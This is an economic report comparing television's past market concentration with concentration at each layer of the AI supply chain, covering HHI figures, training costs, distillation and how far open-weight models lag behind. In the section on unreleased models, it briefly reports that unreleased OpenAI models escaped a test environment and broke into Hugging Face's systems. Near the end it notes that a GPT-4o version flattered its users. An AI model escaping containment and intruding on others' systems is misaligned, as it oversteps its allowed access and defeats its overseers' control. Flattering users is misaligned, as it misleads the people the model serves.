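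Profits were weaker still. CBS had the highest ratings of any network in 1990–91 but lost $85.8 million that year. In 2002 most observers thought the networks as a group were losing money, partly because programmes had become more expensive. Their stations did much better. In 2000 the average commercial station in the ten largest cities kept 46 per cent of its revenue as profit before tax.

Companies that owned both a network and stations could therefore stay profitable while the network itself lost money. The networks lost much of their audience and, with it, some of their power over advertisers, but broadcasting did not become a poor business.

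### Who gained

Local cable companies were the first large winners. In 1990 viewers and advertisers spent $18.4 billion on cable, and advertisers spent $26.7 billion on broadcasting. By 2000 each total had reached $44.8 billion. Subscriptions, a source of revenue that broadcasters did not have, made up $31.9 billion of cable's total. In 1988 NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, warned that one or a few cable companies might become a "bottleneck" between programme makers and viewers, and asked the FCC to investigate. Satellite services sold directly to homes later gave cable some competition, growing from almost no subscribers in 1990 to about 18 per cent of television homes by 2001.

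The next winners were companies that combined a studio, a broadcast network and cable channels. Cooper and Turner count five such groups in the mid-2000s: the owners of ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox, and Time Warner. By Cooper and Turner's measures of output, spending and audience, the five controlled 75 to 80 per cent of the television and film business. They also owned 24 of the 25 largest cable channels.

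The five firms were a less concentrated group than the three networks had been. If the five had been equal in size, with about 15.5 per cent each, they would have added about 1,200 points to the HHI, whereas three networks with 30 per cent each added 2,700. This comparison understates the five firms' power because it ignores their ownership of both programmes and channels, which is Cooper and Turner's main complaint.

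The FCC did not accept that complaint. Its 2002 review of ownership rules used a study by the media scholar Mara Einstein, who found that the variety of programme types in prime time increased after the fin-syn rules ended, even though fewer companies made the programmes. Kunz objects that the FCC had adopted the rules to increase the number of independent producers, not the variety of programmes, and that Einstein's figures showed that the number of producers fell sharply. He also argues that the FCC consistently understated concentration by using incomplete data. Einstein asked the FCC to treat her work as a contribution to a wider discussion. She and Kunz agree that the number of suppliers fell. The dispute is over whether that matters if viewers still see varied programmes.

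Streaming companies have since taken much of the five groups' audience. Nielsen's Media Distributor Gauge adds up viewing by parent company across broadcast, cable and streaming. Three reports on the August 2025 edition give shares for 14 companies: TV Technology's *YouTube, Disney, Netflix Remain on Top of Nielsen's Media Distributor Rankings* (2025), MediaPost's *Disney, Fox See August Football Viewing Hikes* and TheWrap's *YouTube, Disney, Netflix Hold Steady as Top 3 Most-Watched for August* (2025).

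| Company | Share of all television use | HHI points |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 13.1 per cent | 172 |
| Disney (ABC) | 9.5 per cent | 90 |
| Netflix | 8.7 per cent | 76 |
| NBCUniversal (NBC) | 7.6 per cent | 58 |
| Paramount (CBS) | 7.1 per cent | 50 |
| Fox | 6.7 per cent | 45 |
| Warner Bros. Discovery | 5.8 per cent | 34 |
| Seven smaller companies | 13.3 per cent together | 33 |

The HHI is about 560 points. The 14 companies had 71.8 per cent of television use, and the rest was gaming, unidentified viewing and very small companies. If the 14 are treated as the whole market, the HHI rises to about 1,080. Both figures are well below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. The owners of the three original networks together had 24.2 per cent of television use, including their cable channels and streaming services.

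These figures are less reassuring than they look, because national shares can hide a lack of choice locally. The index also counts YouTube as one company, although independent creators make its videos. YouTube's share rose from 7.9 per cent in November 2023 to 15.8 per cent in August 2026. The figure excludes programmes on YouTube TV, its live television service, because Nielsen credits them to the channels that made them, as Rijo explains.

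Mergers are also continuing. Fox has agreed to buy the streaming company Roku for about $22 billion, and MediaPost's *Nielsen* (2026) puts their combined share of viewing in spring 2026 at 9.9 per cent, which would have been the third largest. A merger adds twice the product of the two firms' shares to the HHI. With the August 2025 figures, that is 2 × 6.7 × 2.8, or about 38 points. The merger would therefore change the index very little, even if it gives the company more control over which services viewers see first on their sets.

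### Ranking the causes

Streaming is the main reason broadcasting has lost so much of its audience in recent years, but it came too late to explain the losses of the 1980s. The ranking below covers the networks' fall from almost 90 per cent of the audience in 1979–80 to 62 per cent in 1992.

Cable and satellite channels rank first among the causes. In the late 1980s they gained two-thirds of the prime-time audience that the networks' affiliates lost, and the networks' share fell much faster in cable homes than in others. The best argument against ranking them first is that cable had existed since the 1940s and grew large only when the FCC allowed it to, which would make it a means of the decline rather than a cause. But cable systems also needed attractive channels to grow, and pay subscriptions had multiplied before the FCC lifted its quota on distant signals.

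The federal decisions that let cable and satellites grow rank second among the causes. They include the opening of the satellite business, without which a national cable channel would have been much more expensive to distribute. Their effect overlaps almost entirely with cable's, so we can't give them a separate number of points. Someone who sees cable as an available technology that the government had held back would rank them first, though HBO started its satellite service while most of the restrictions were still in force.

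New independent stations and Fox rank third. They gained 4.1 points in the late 1980s, about half as much as cable. Cable also deserves some of the credit for their gain. But the ranking may understate their effect, because Nielsen counted the audience of Turner's Atlanta station under independents in 1984–85 and probably under cable later.

Videocassettes rank fourth, although the Seventh Circuit named them beside cable as a primary reason for the networks' losses. The Nielsen prime-time shares in the table cover only broadcast and cable channels, so they do not count an evening spent watching a rented film. Taped programmes were often the networks' own. Markert argues that rented films also hurt pay channels, which had relied on showing recent films first. Videocassettes might still deserve a higher rank because they took viewing time as well as share from the networks, and a household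 watching a tape at nine in the evening was not watching the advertisements that paid for network programmes.

The rules on programme ownership and evening schedules rank last among the causes. The networks' share held steady for the first ten years of the rules, and the number of companies producing prime-time programmes fell. The rules may have had a slower effect by guaranteeing independent stations a supply of reruns and a protected hour in the early evening until cable carried them to more homes. But those stations still needed viewers who could receive them, which the rules did nothing to provide.

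## How concentrated AI is at each layer, from models to chip-making machines

A company that trains AI models depends on a chain of suppliers. It rents or builds data centres and fills them with specialised chips. The chip companies rely on a few firms for memory, assembly and the machines that print circuits. Economists call the suppliers' end of the chain upstream and the customers' end downstream. Akimitsu measured concentration at most of these layers as of July 2026 using the HHI, the sum of squared market shares.

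| Layer | Largest suppliers | HHI | Equal-sized firms with the same HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model use | One developer with 19 per cent, no other with 16 | About 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | Three companies with 63 per cent together | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three companies with the whole market | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC with 90 per cent | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | ASML with the whole market | 10,000 | 1 |

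Models and cloud computing fall below 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the American threshold for a highly concentrated market, while the layers upstream are far above it. Akimitsu concludes that the debate about competition in AI has focused on its most competitive part. He is right that the chip layers are more concentrated than most people assume. But his figure for models is the least reliable in the table, and other measures of that market give an HHI up to three and a half times as high.

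### Where the figure for model use comes from

The HHI of 1,150 comes from a single marketplace, OpenRouter, which sells access to hundreds of models from different developers through one connection. Customers can switch models by changing a name in their software, and they pay the developer's posted price plus a small fee, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). OpenRouter publishes the number of tokens (short pieces of text that models read and write) each model processes. Akimitsu calculated the HHI from each developer's share of these tokens on 20 July 2026.

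OpenRouter handles a small part of the world's AI use, about 2 per cent of all tokens according to Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated just under 1 per cent of the market. In May 2026 OpenRouter was processing roughly 100 trillion tokens a month, while Google alone reported 3.2 quadrillion a month. By October 2026 OpenRouter was processing 164 trillion tokens a week, so its share may have grown since.

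OpenRouter's data probably make the market look more evenly divided than it is. OpenRouter's own researchers, in *State of AI* (2026), call the data "a representative lens" on large-scale use, but its average account uses more than five models, and seven in ten accounts buy from at least two providers. A company that has settled on one developer has little reason to pay OpenRouter a fee, and people who use a chatbot through a subscription do not appear in its figures. Borri and colleagues think the data probably over-represent sophisticated users and software developers, who are the customers most likely to shop around.

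Chinese developers' share of the AI market looks much larger when measured by usage than by revenue. Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 per cent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, and American developers drew 33 per cent. Yet China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to an October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Revenue understates how much people use these models, because a company that runs one on its own hardware may pay the developer nothing. Even so, firms with so little revenue seem unlikely to supply two-thirds of the world's AI use. Akimitsu calls the OpenRouter figure a proxy and warns that it is a snapshot of one platform.

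### Tokens and dollars

Measured concentration depends even more on whether one counts tokens or dollars than on which marketplace one examines. Borri and colleagues, who had data on what OpenRouter's customers paid, calculated an HHI for the week of 13 April 2026 of 1,117 by tokens, close to Akimitsu's figure, and 3,436 by dollars. Those figures are equivalent to business split evenly among about nine developers by tokens and about three by dollars.

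The difference comes from price. Open-weight models processed 48.4 per cent of the tokens that week but brought in 15.3 per cent of the money, so closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, earned about five times as much per token. The gap between broadcasters and cable in 2001 was smaller, at about 2.2 times.

Between January 2024 and April 2026, the HHI by tokens fell from 1,509 to 1,117, while the HHI by dollars rose from 1,996 to 3,436. Open-weight models took a large amount of cheap work, and a few developers gained a larger share of the expensive work.

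Surveys of business customers give an even higher figure. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report from a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, draws on a September survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers. According to a summary by the Chinese business journalist 岳 (2026), *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, the report estimates that Anthropic received 55 per cent of what companies spent on access to language models through programming interfaces, OpenAI 31 per cent and Google 9 per cent. A year earlier the shares were 40, 27 and 21 per cent.

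Those three shares alone give an HHI of about 4,070 in 2026, up from about 2,770 in 2025. Three equal television networks would have had 3,333. Menlo Ventures also found that open-weight models had 19 per cent of American companies' tokens but only 4 per cent of their spending. This is what its prices imply. At 13 cents per million tokens for open-weight models and 70 cents for closed ones,

open-weight share of spending = (19 × 0.13) ÷ (19 × 0.13 + 81 × 0.70) ≈ 4 per cent

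Chinese developers received 89 per cent of that 4 per cent, or about 3.6 per cent of the total.

Menlo Ventures has a financial interest in Anthropic's success, and other surveys have produced different results. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from another venture capital firm, a16z, put OpenAI's share of business spending at about 56 per cent while Anthropic was still catching up. In August 2026 the trade publication VentureBeat asked companies which platform they mainly used to build AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Of the 162 that named one, 33 per cent chose OpenAI, 24 per cent Google and 11 per cent Anthropic (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). These shares give an HHI of at least 1,770, but the survey counts a small company's choice the same as a large one's.

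The surveys disagree about which company leads, but in both that measure spending, one company has more than half. A 55 per cent share alone adds about 3,000 points to the HHI, so the market is highly concentrated by spending whichever company leads.

Revenue also suggests high concentration, although it is harder to compare. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* (May 2026) covers only start-ups, so it excludes Google, the third leading developer. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI split that 89 per cent equally, the HHI would be 3,960. The two companies also count sales through cloud companies differently. Anthropic records the full price and OpenAI records only its own cut, as Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* explains. Anthropic's share therefore looks larger than it would if both used OpenAI's method.

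### Counting developers and countries

Market shares show who has customers now, but concentration can also be measured by counting the companies that can make a leading model. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tracks the frontier of language models, meaning those with the best performance at each price. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the number of developers with a model on this frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and that a model usually stays there for only a few months. Because the frontier includes cheap models, the count does not mean that eight companies can match the most capable model.

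*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) also found frequent turnover among leading models and developers. Spending data from Borri and colleagues suggest that much of this turnover comes from companies replacing their own models, just as a television network could cancel most of its shows and remain one of the three major networks. In the last 90 days of their data, only 35 per cent of the ten models with the highest revenue on OpenRouter were still in the top ten twelve weeks later, compared with 80 per cent of the ten leading developers.

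Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that concentration fell steadily, from an HHI of 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 per cent, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek rose from zero to 13 per cent within 18 months. DeepSeek's large share suggests that Du's figures reflect use more than spending. Du calls the 2026 market moderately concentrated, using the threshold of 2,500 that American agencies abandoned in 2023, but it is highly concentrated by the current threshold.

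Akimitsu also counted how many frontier models each organisation released, using Epoch AI's database. The HHI by developer was only about 490 in 2025, because dozens of organisations released at least one model. Grouped by country, the same releases give an HHI of at least 4,040, because Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American organisations 68. His country figure for 2026 is 5,539, up from 2,977 in 2023. An HHI above 5,000 means that one country made more than half of the models, but the 2026 figure covers only 23 models released by July and could change a good deal by the end of the year.

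| What the measure counts | Date | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released, by developer | 2025 | About 490 |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | April 2026 | 1,117 |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | July 2026 | About 1,150 |
| Companies' main platform for AI agents | August 2026 | At least 1,770 |
| Du's market shares | Early 2026 | 2,086 |
| Dollars spent on OpenRouter | April 2026 | 3,436 |
| American companies' spending on model access | September 2026 | About 4,070 |
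| Frontier models released, by country | January–July 2026 | 5,539 |

Counts of releases and tokens show how many organisations can supply a usable model, which matters to a customer who wants an alternative or a government that wants to know who is building AI. Spending is a better guide to market power because it shows which models customers will pay more for when cheaper ones are available. The OpenRouter figure of 1,150 is therefore good evidence that customers have many models to choose from, but not that the leading developers lack market power.

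### Cloud computing

Cloud companies rent out computers in their data centres. A model developer can use them to train a model without building a data centre, and many businesses use models through the cloud company they already have. The three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, had 63 per cent of the market in 2025, according to the Synergy Research Group figures that Akimitsu uses. His HHI of 1,410 is only slightly higher than the 1,323 that three equal shares of 21 per cent would give.

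This figure measures revenue from all cloud services, including ordinary websites and company databases, so it may not show who controls the chips that AI needs. Specialised firms such as Crusoe and IREN also rent out computers for AI, and they matter more in that narrower market than in cloud services as a whole. The OECD puts the top three's share of the cloud market at 74 per cent in 2023. That figure and the 63 per cent come from different sources, so the difference could reflect a real decline or a narrower definition of the market.

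The HHI also measures the cloud and models as separate markets, although the same companies work in both. Google develops leading models and owns one of the three largest clouds. Anthropic shares revenue with Amazon and Google, and OpenAI must give Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue until 2030, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits 80 billion*. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that competing models may depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier. A customer who switches models may therefore still rely on the same company's data centres.

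### Chips, memory and packaging

AI models run on accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia designs most of them. Akimitsu puts the leading company's market share at about 86 per cent in 2025, and the OECD puts Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors, the main type of accelerator, at 90 per cent in 2023. Akimitsu does not calculate an HHI because he has no shares for the smaller firms, but with the leader at 86 per cent it would lie between 7,396 and 7,592, the figure if a single rival supplied the rest.

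Designers like Nvidia use specialised software to lay out a chip. Three companies supply 74 per cent of this software, and the market's HHI is 2,030. The designers then pay other companies to make the chips. Factories in Taiwan produce 92 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, the ones that do the calculating.

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, fast memory chips stacked beside the processor to feed it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of it. Akimitsu reports that the largest has about 57 per cent of the market and that the HHI is 4,174, which is what shares of 57, 22 and 21 per cent would give.

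Packaging joins the processor and its memory into one working accelerator. The Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that AI chips need. Akimitsu's HHI of 8,100 is that share squared. His figures are slightly low because he leaves out small firms that his sources report only as a group, but even a single rival with the other 10 per cent would add only 100 points. How the market is defined matters more. His figure covers CoWoS, TSMC's name for its own technique, and a broader definition that included other methods of joining chips would probably give TSMC a smaller share. The narrow definition is reasonable as long as makers of AI accelerators cannot easily switch to another method.

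### Lithography machines

Chip factories print circuits onto silicon with light, a process called lithography. The most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength can draw finer patterns. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of these machines, so the market for them has an HHI of 10,000. Including the lithography machines that other companies make for less advanced chips would lower the HHI. But those machines cannot fully replace ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines in a factory that makes leading AI chips, so Akimitsu's narrow market boundary fits the question.

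*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) agrees with Akimitsu that hardware is more concentrated than models. It uses more than 13,000 public documents to map business ties between companies, such as supply deals, investments and partnerships, and treats each company's share of the ties as its market share. The resulting HHI is about 540 for chips and other hardware, 360 for models and 260 for data. These figures are far lower than Akimitsu's because each covers hundreds of companies and a small contract counts as much as a huge one.

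Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising because the most connected tenth of companies have a growing share of the ties. But their evidence is mixed, since they also report a rise in the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI, which would mean that the HHI has fallen.

A high HHI also does not show how much a supplier could raise the cost of AI. Akimitsu uses a standard result from economics for small price changes:

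percentage rise in a product's cost = input's share of that cost × percentage rise in the input's price

If an input makes up 1 per cent of a chip's cost, a 10 per cent rise in its price raises the chip's cost by only 0.1 per cent. But if the input's only supplier stops selling, the factory cannot make the chip at all. Akimitsu's main example is gallium, a metal that makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost. China produces 99 per cent of it. His concentration index (HHI) of 9,804 for gallium treats China as one supplier, so it measures a government's power to cut off exports rather than any company's market power.

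### Models that no market share records

All of these measures of the model market cover only models that people outside the developer can use. The leading developers also have stronger models that they have not released, and these models add nothing to their shares of tokens or revenue, even if their own researchers use them every day.

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Cen and colleagues found 35 documents describing the incident. The public learned what the models could do from the breach. Usage rankings and spending surveys could not have included the models because they were unreleased.

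Suppose two developers have equally good public models and half the market each, which gives an HHI of 5,000. One of them then trains a much stronger model and keeps it for its own research. The HHI stays at 5,000, although that developer now has a large lead and may use it to build its next model faster. A television network would have gained little from a programme it never broadcast, so audience figures measured most of what mattered about the networks' position.

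Developers can also sell a model only to selected customers. The OECD warns that this could favour large companies in fields such as cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance, giving them the best models while their smaller competitors had to use weaker ones. Market shares would not show which customers the developer had refused.

A developer's share of the world's computing power reflects some of this hidden activity, because training and research use chips whether or not a model is released. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. By this measure the leading developers look less dominant than they do by spending. Compute indicates how much a company could train, but two developers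 with the same number of chips may produce models of very different capability.

### Where television's bottleneck was

Television's bottleneck was at the other end of the chain, closest to the customer, where the 1952 channel plan left too few good local stations for a fourth network. AI's upstream suppliers do not limit the number of developers in this way. Nvidia and the cloud companies that rent out its chips can supply any number of them. A chip shortage limits the total computing available to developers, and each developer's share depends on what it can pay and whom the suppliers prefer to serve.

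Suppliers have reasons to prefer some customers. Nvidia has discussed investing in OpenAI, and the amounts reported in February 2026 ranged from about $20 billion to as much as $100 billion. Google sells cloud services to companies whose models compete with its own. The closest parallel in television is the local cable company of the 1980s, which could decide which channels its subscribers received.

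The FCC alone also regulated television's scarce layer, and it could have eased the shortage by changing its own plan. No single government has that power over AI's suppliers, since ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. American competition agencies can review mergers between domestic cloud companies or model developers, but Akimitsu points out that they cannot create a second maker of lithography machines. Governments that want to influence these layers rely instead on export controls and subsidies for new factories.

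## Whether the cost of training and the need for data keep rivals out

Chipmakers and cloud companies sell to many AI developers, so concentration among suppliers does not explain why so few developers lead. A simpler explanation is the cost of training a leading model. If that cost is high enough, only a few companies can earn it back, whatever regulators do. In the extreme case, the industry is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve the market more cheaply than two.

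### The cost condition

In symbols, a market is a natural monopoly if

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

where C is the total cost of supplying a quantity, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the amounts two separate firms would supply. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, illustrate the condition with a factory that can make every table-tennis ball the world wants. A second factory would be a waste. Competition would also push the price of a ball down to the cost of making one more, so neither owner would recover the cost of the building.

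An AI developer has similar costs. If training a model costs F and answering each query costs c, one developer serving Q queries pays F + cQ. Two developers sharing those queries pay 2F + cQ, because each has to train its own model. By this formula AI is a natural monopoly, but so is any business with a fixed cost and a constant running cost, including television programming and most software. Many such businesses have plenty of competitors. What matters in practice is how large F is compared with what customers will pay:

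number of firms that can break even = (total revenue − total running costs) ÷ F

The result is an upper limit, since prices usually fall when more firms enter.

Goldstein and Salib give rough figures for OpenAI in 2025: $13 billion in revenue, perhaps $5 billion to run its models and, by outside guesses, $1 billion to train one. Two firms sharing the same customers would spend $7 billion where one firm would spend $6 billion, so competition would waste $1 billion. But the $8 billion left after running costs would pay for eight training bills, and Goldstein and Salib conclude that the fixed cost is too small to keep rivals out. That conclusion depends heavily on the $1 billion figure, which covers a single model. If research, failed experiments and salaries brought the true fixed cost to $5 billion, the $8 billion would cover only one firm's fixed cost (8 ÷ 5 = 1.6).

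They also point out that once the first factory is full, a new firm may be able to build the next one as cheaply as the existing firm could. This holds for table-tennis balls but not for AI. A developer that fills its data centres can rent more and copy its model onto the new chips for almost nothing, whereas a new developer has to train a model first.

### Why a few developers might win

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) expect only one or a few general models to survive for each broad kind of use, such as writing text or making images, because of the cost of computing and the need for data. Text from the web was once free, but some of its owners now charge for it. Other data was never free. For example, Google paid $2.1 billion for Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, partly to get its health records. Even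 free data often needs cleaning and labelling before a developer can use it.

They also described a feedback effect, in which the developer of the first successful product uses its users' questions and reactions to improve it, and the better product attracts more users. They doubted that open-weight models would break this pattern, because anyone running such a model for millions of people still needs a large cloud company. Meta's licence for its Llama models also required Meta's approval for any service with more than 700 million users.

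In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), the policy researcher Jai Vipra and the economist Anton Korinek predicted a strong tendency towards natural monopoly among the most capable models and intense competition behind them. A year later, the frontier had become crowded. OpenAI's GPT-4 had been well ahead of everything else in 2023, but *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra 2024) reports that by November 2024, 16 developers had produced models better than the original GPT-4. One of them, Elon Musk's company xAI, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

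Korinek and Vipra still thought the large number of competitors might not last. Spending on computing for the leading training runs had grown about 3.1-fold a year. If the market stayed the same size, the number of firms it could support would shrink at the same rate. They pointed to the digital platforms of the early 2000s, many of which lost money for years until one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. But the market for AI was growing too, and they could not tell whether it would grow faster than the cost of training.

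### Training bills and the market that pays them

So far the market has grown about as fast as the cost of training. Korinek and Vipra put the whole market for generative AI, which produces text, images and code, at $3 billion in 2023. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Anthropic's revenue alone was running at more than $65 billion a year by August 2026. OpenAI's had passed $25 billion a year in March, according to a press report that Goldstein and Salib cite. Together that is at least 30 times the 2023 market. Spending that grew 3.1-fold a year for three years would also have risen about 30-fold. The formula therefore gives no sign that the market has less room for competitors than before, although two companies took most of the growth.

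The estimates of training costs come from outside the companies. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) collects those for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Released | Estimated training cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | $43,000 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | $4–5 million |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $60–100 million |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | About $500 million |

In April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. OpenAI then used less computing to pre-train GPT-5, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, than it had for GPT-4.5, and relied more on later stages of training. Grogan concludes that a leading model no longer needs an enormous pre-training run and that high training costs were never a lasting barrier. But the later stages also use computing, so moving spending to them does not necessarily reduce the total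 cost.

The leaders' spending plans look like a much bigger barrier to rivals than any single training run. Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 listed roughly $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is almost 14 times its annualized revenue in August. But it would be wrong to use $895 billion as F in the formula, because much of this computing will answer customers' queries, and two firms sharing those customers would need about as much of it in total as one firm would. The commitments therefore do not make AI a natural monopoly, though they make Anthropic's costs less flexible, since it owes the money even if sales disappoint. A rival that wanted as many customers would also need computing on a similar scale.

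### What a follower pays

Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that a rival need not spend as much as the leader, because training a model of any given quality soon becomes cheaper. They cite a March 2024 estimate from the research group Epoch AI that better techniques halve the cost every eight months. They write that if the price of railway tracks had halved that often, a competitor could soon have laid a line beside the first and competed on price.

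At that rate,

follower's bill = leader's bill × (½)^(months of delay ÷ 8)

| | Leader | Follower after 6 months | Follower after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the leader's bill | 100 per cent | 59 per cent | 35 per cent |
| A $1 billion model | $1 billion | $595 million | $354 million |
| A $10 billion model | $10 billion | $5.9 billion | $3.5 billion |

Goldstein and Salib say that matching the leading model six months later is cheap, but at the rate they give, the cost falls by only 41 per cent in that time. If the leader's model cost $10 billion, a rival would still need $5.9 billion to match it, which is a considerable barrier. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost further, and the rate may have changed since 2024.

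In *The plunging price of thought*, Emberson and Roodman (2026) found a faster decline, with the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falling 13-fold a year. They measured the cost of running models, so their figure does not apply to a follower's training costs.

Some followers have done much better than the table suggests. OpenAI reportedly spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. About 21 months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training a better model, V3, for just over $5 million. If the cost had halved every eight months, it would have fallen only to about $16 million. Critics replied that DeepSeek's figure left out the research needed to find such a cheap method. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure also leaves out research, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for around $5 million. This is a good answer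 for a company that wants one model of that quality, but a company that wants to stay a few months behind the leaders has to pay researchers every year.

A follower can also save money by aiming slightly lower. Goldstein and Salib note that doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing. If it takes a thousandfold increase, performance is proportional to computing raised to the power of about 0.1, and a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing reaches 79 per cent of the leader's performance (0.1^0.1 ≈ 0.79). It is unclear whether customers would accept this lower performance.

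However, a small budget can keep a company from benefiting from better training methods, because many improvements help only in very large runs, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. In his invented example, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A follower spending a third as much as the leader would lose little from this, but one spending a thousandth as much could lose a lot.

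Finally, followers can use distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a leading model and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer gets training examples without paying for the research that made them possible. Vipra and Korinek described open models built this way, such as Alpaca, as early as 2023. Cloutier and colleagues think distillation is one reason "nothing stays secret forever" in AI.

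Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation. A company can distil only models it can query. If the leaders kept their best models to themselves or sold them only to selected customers, followers that depend on distillation would fall further behind, while those that do their own research would be less affected.

### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models give the best measure of the lag, because outsiders can test them freely. On Epoch AI's general capability index, the best open-weight models were an average of three months behind when Epoch AI measured the gap in October 2025, and an average of four months behind in the first months of 2026. The gap is wider for some skills. It is six to seven months in computer security (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*) and about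 seven months on a test that uses photographs of furniture assembly (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*).

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long each task would take a skilled person. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's. The most recent comparison, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score.

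| What the test measures | Date | Open-weight lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability | January–May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Computer security | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Lee and Barry |
| General capability, best open model | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
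| General capability, best American open model | 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |

The open model Raschka ranks best, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was only 64 days behind when its developer released it on 4 November. His method adds a day to the lag each day until a better open model appears. The major open models he lists since 2024 were two to six months behind at release.

These figures support Goldstein and Salib's claim that followers arrive within months. Customers also use the followers' models heavily. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Fireworks, a company that runs open models for others, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice what OpenAI handled through its API at the end of March.

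It is less clear whether the gap is closing. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, each starting with a breakthrough by a leading company, and find that open models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. Epoch AI found the gap slightly wider in 2026 than in 2025. Both can be right, because Cloutier and colleagues time how long open models take to match the first closed model of an era, while Epoch AI compares open models with leaders that keep improving. In Mozilla's figures, the length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but that is hard to believe because the lag has held steady for two years.

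All these measures cover only public models. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the true lag could be longer.

### User data and built environments

Korinek and Vipra largely agree with Goldstein and Salib about user data. They accept that a developer gains something from its users' data but do not consider it the main source of improvement. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a lagging firm can even benefit if each extra batch of data is worth much less than the last. Goldstein and Salib think that too much user data can do harm. They blame too much training on what users liked for the trouble OpenAI had in April 2025 with a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

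Their larger point concerns reinforcement learning, which had become a central method of improving models by 2025. A developer has the model make many attempts at problems with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics, and training strengthens whatever in the model produced the correct answers. Progress depends on engineers who can build good virtual environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises and a program scores the results, and doesn't require millions of customers. This weakens the argument about feedback from users, which Narechania and Sitaraman published before the method became so important.

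However, engineers have to design and test environments, and a model may need an enormous number of attempts to learn from them. Korinek and Vipra observe that such techniques replace training data with computing. The advantage may have moved from the company with the most users to the company with the most chips, though in practice these may be the same company.

The lags in the table give an indirect test. If the need for good environments were a serious barrier, open models should be furthest behind in skills that depend on specialised practice. They are further behind in computer security than in general capability, which fits, but this is weak evidence because their developers may have put less effort into security. If the barrier does explain the difference, it has added only two or three months to the gap.

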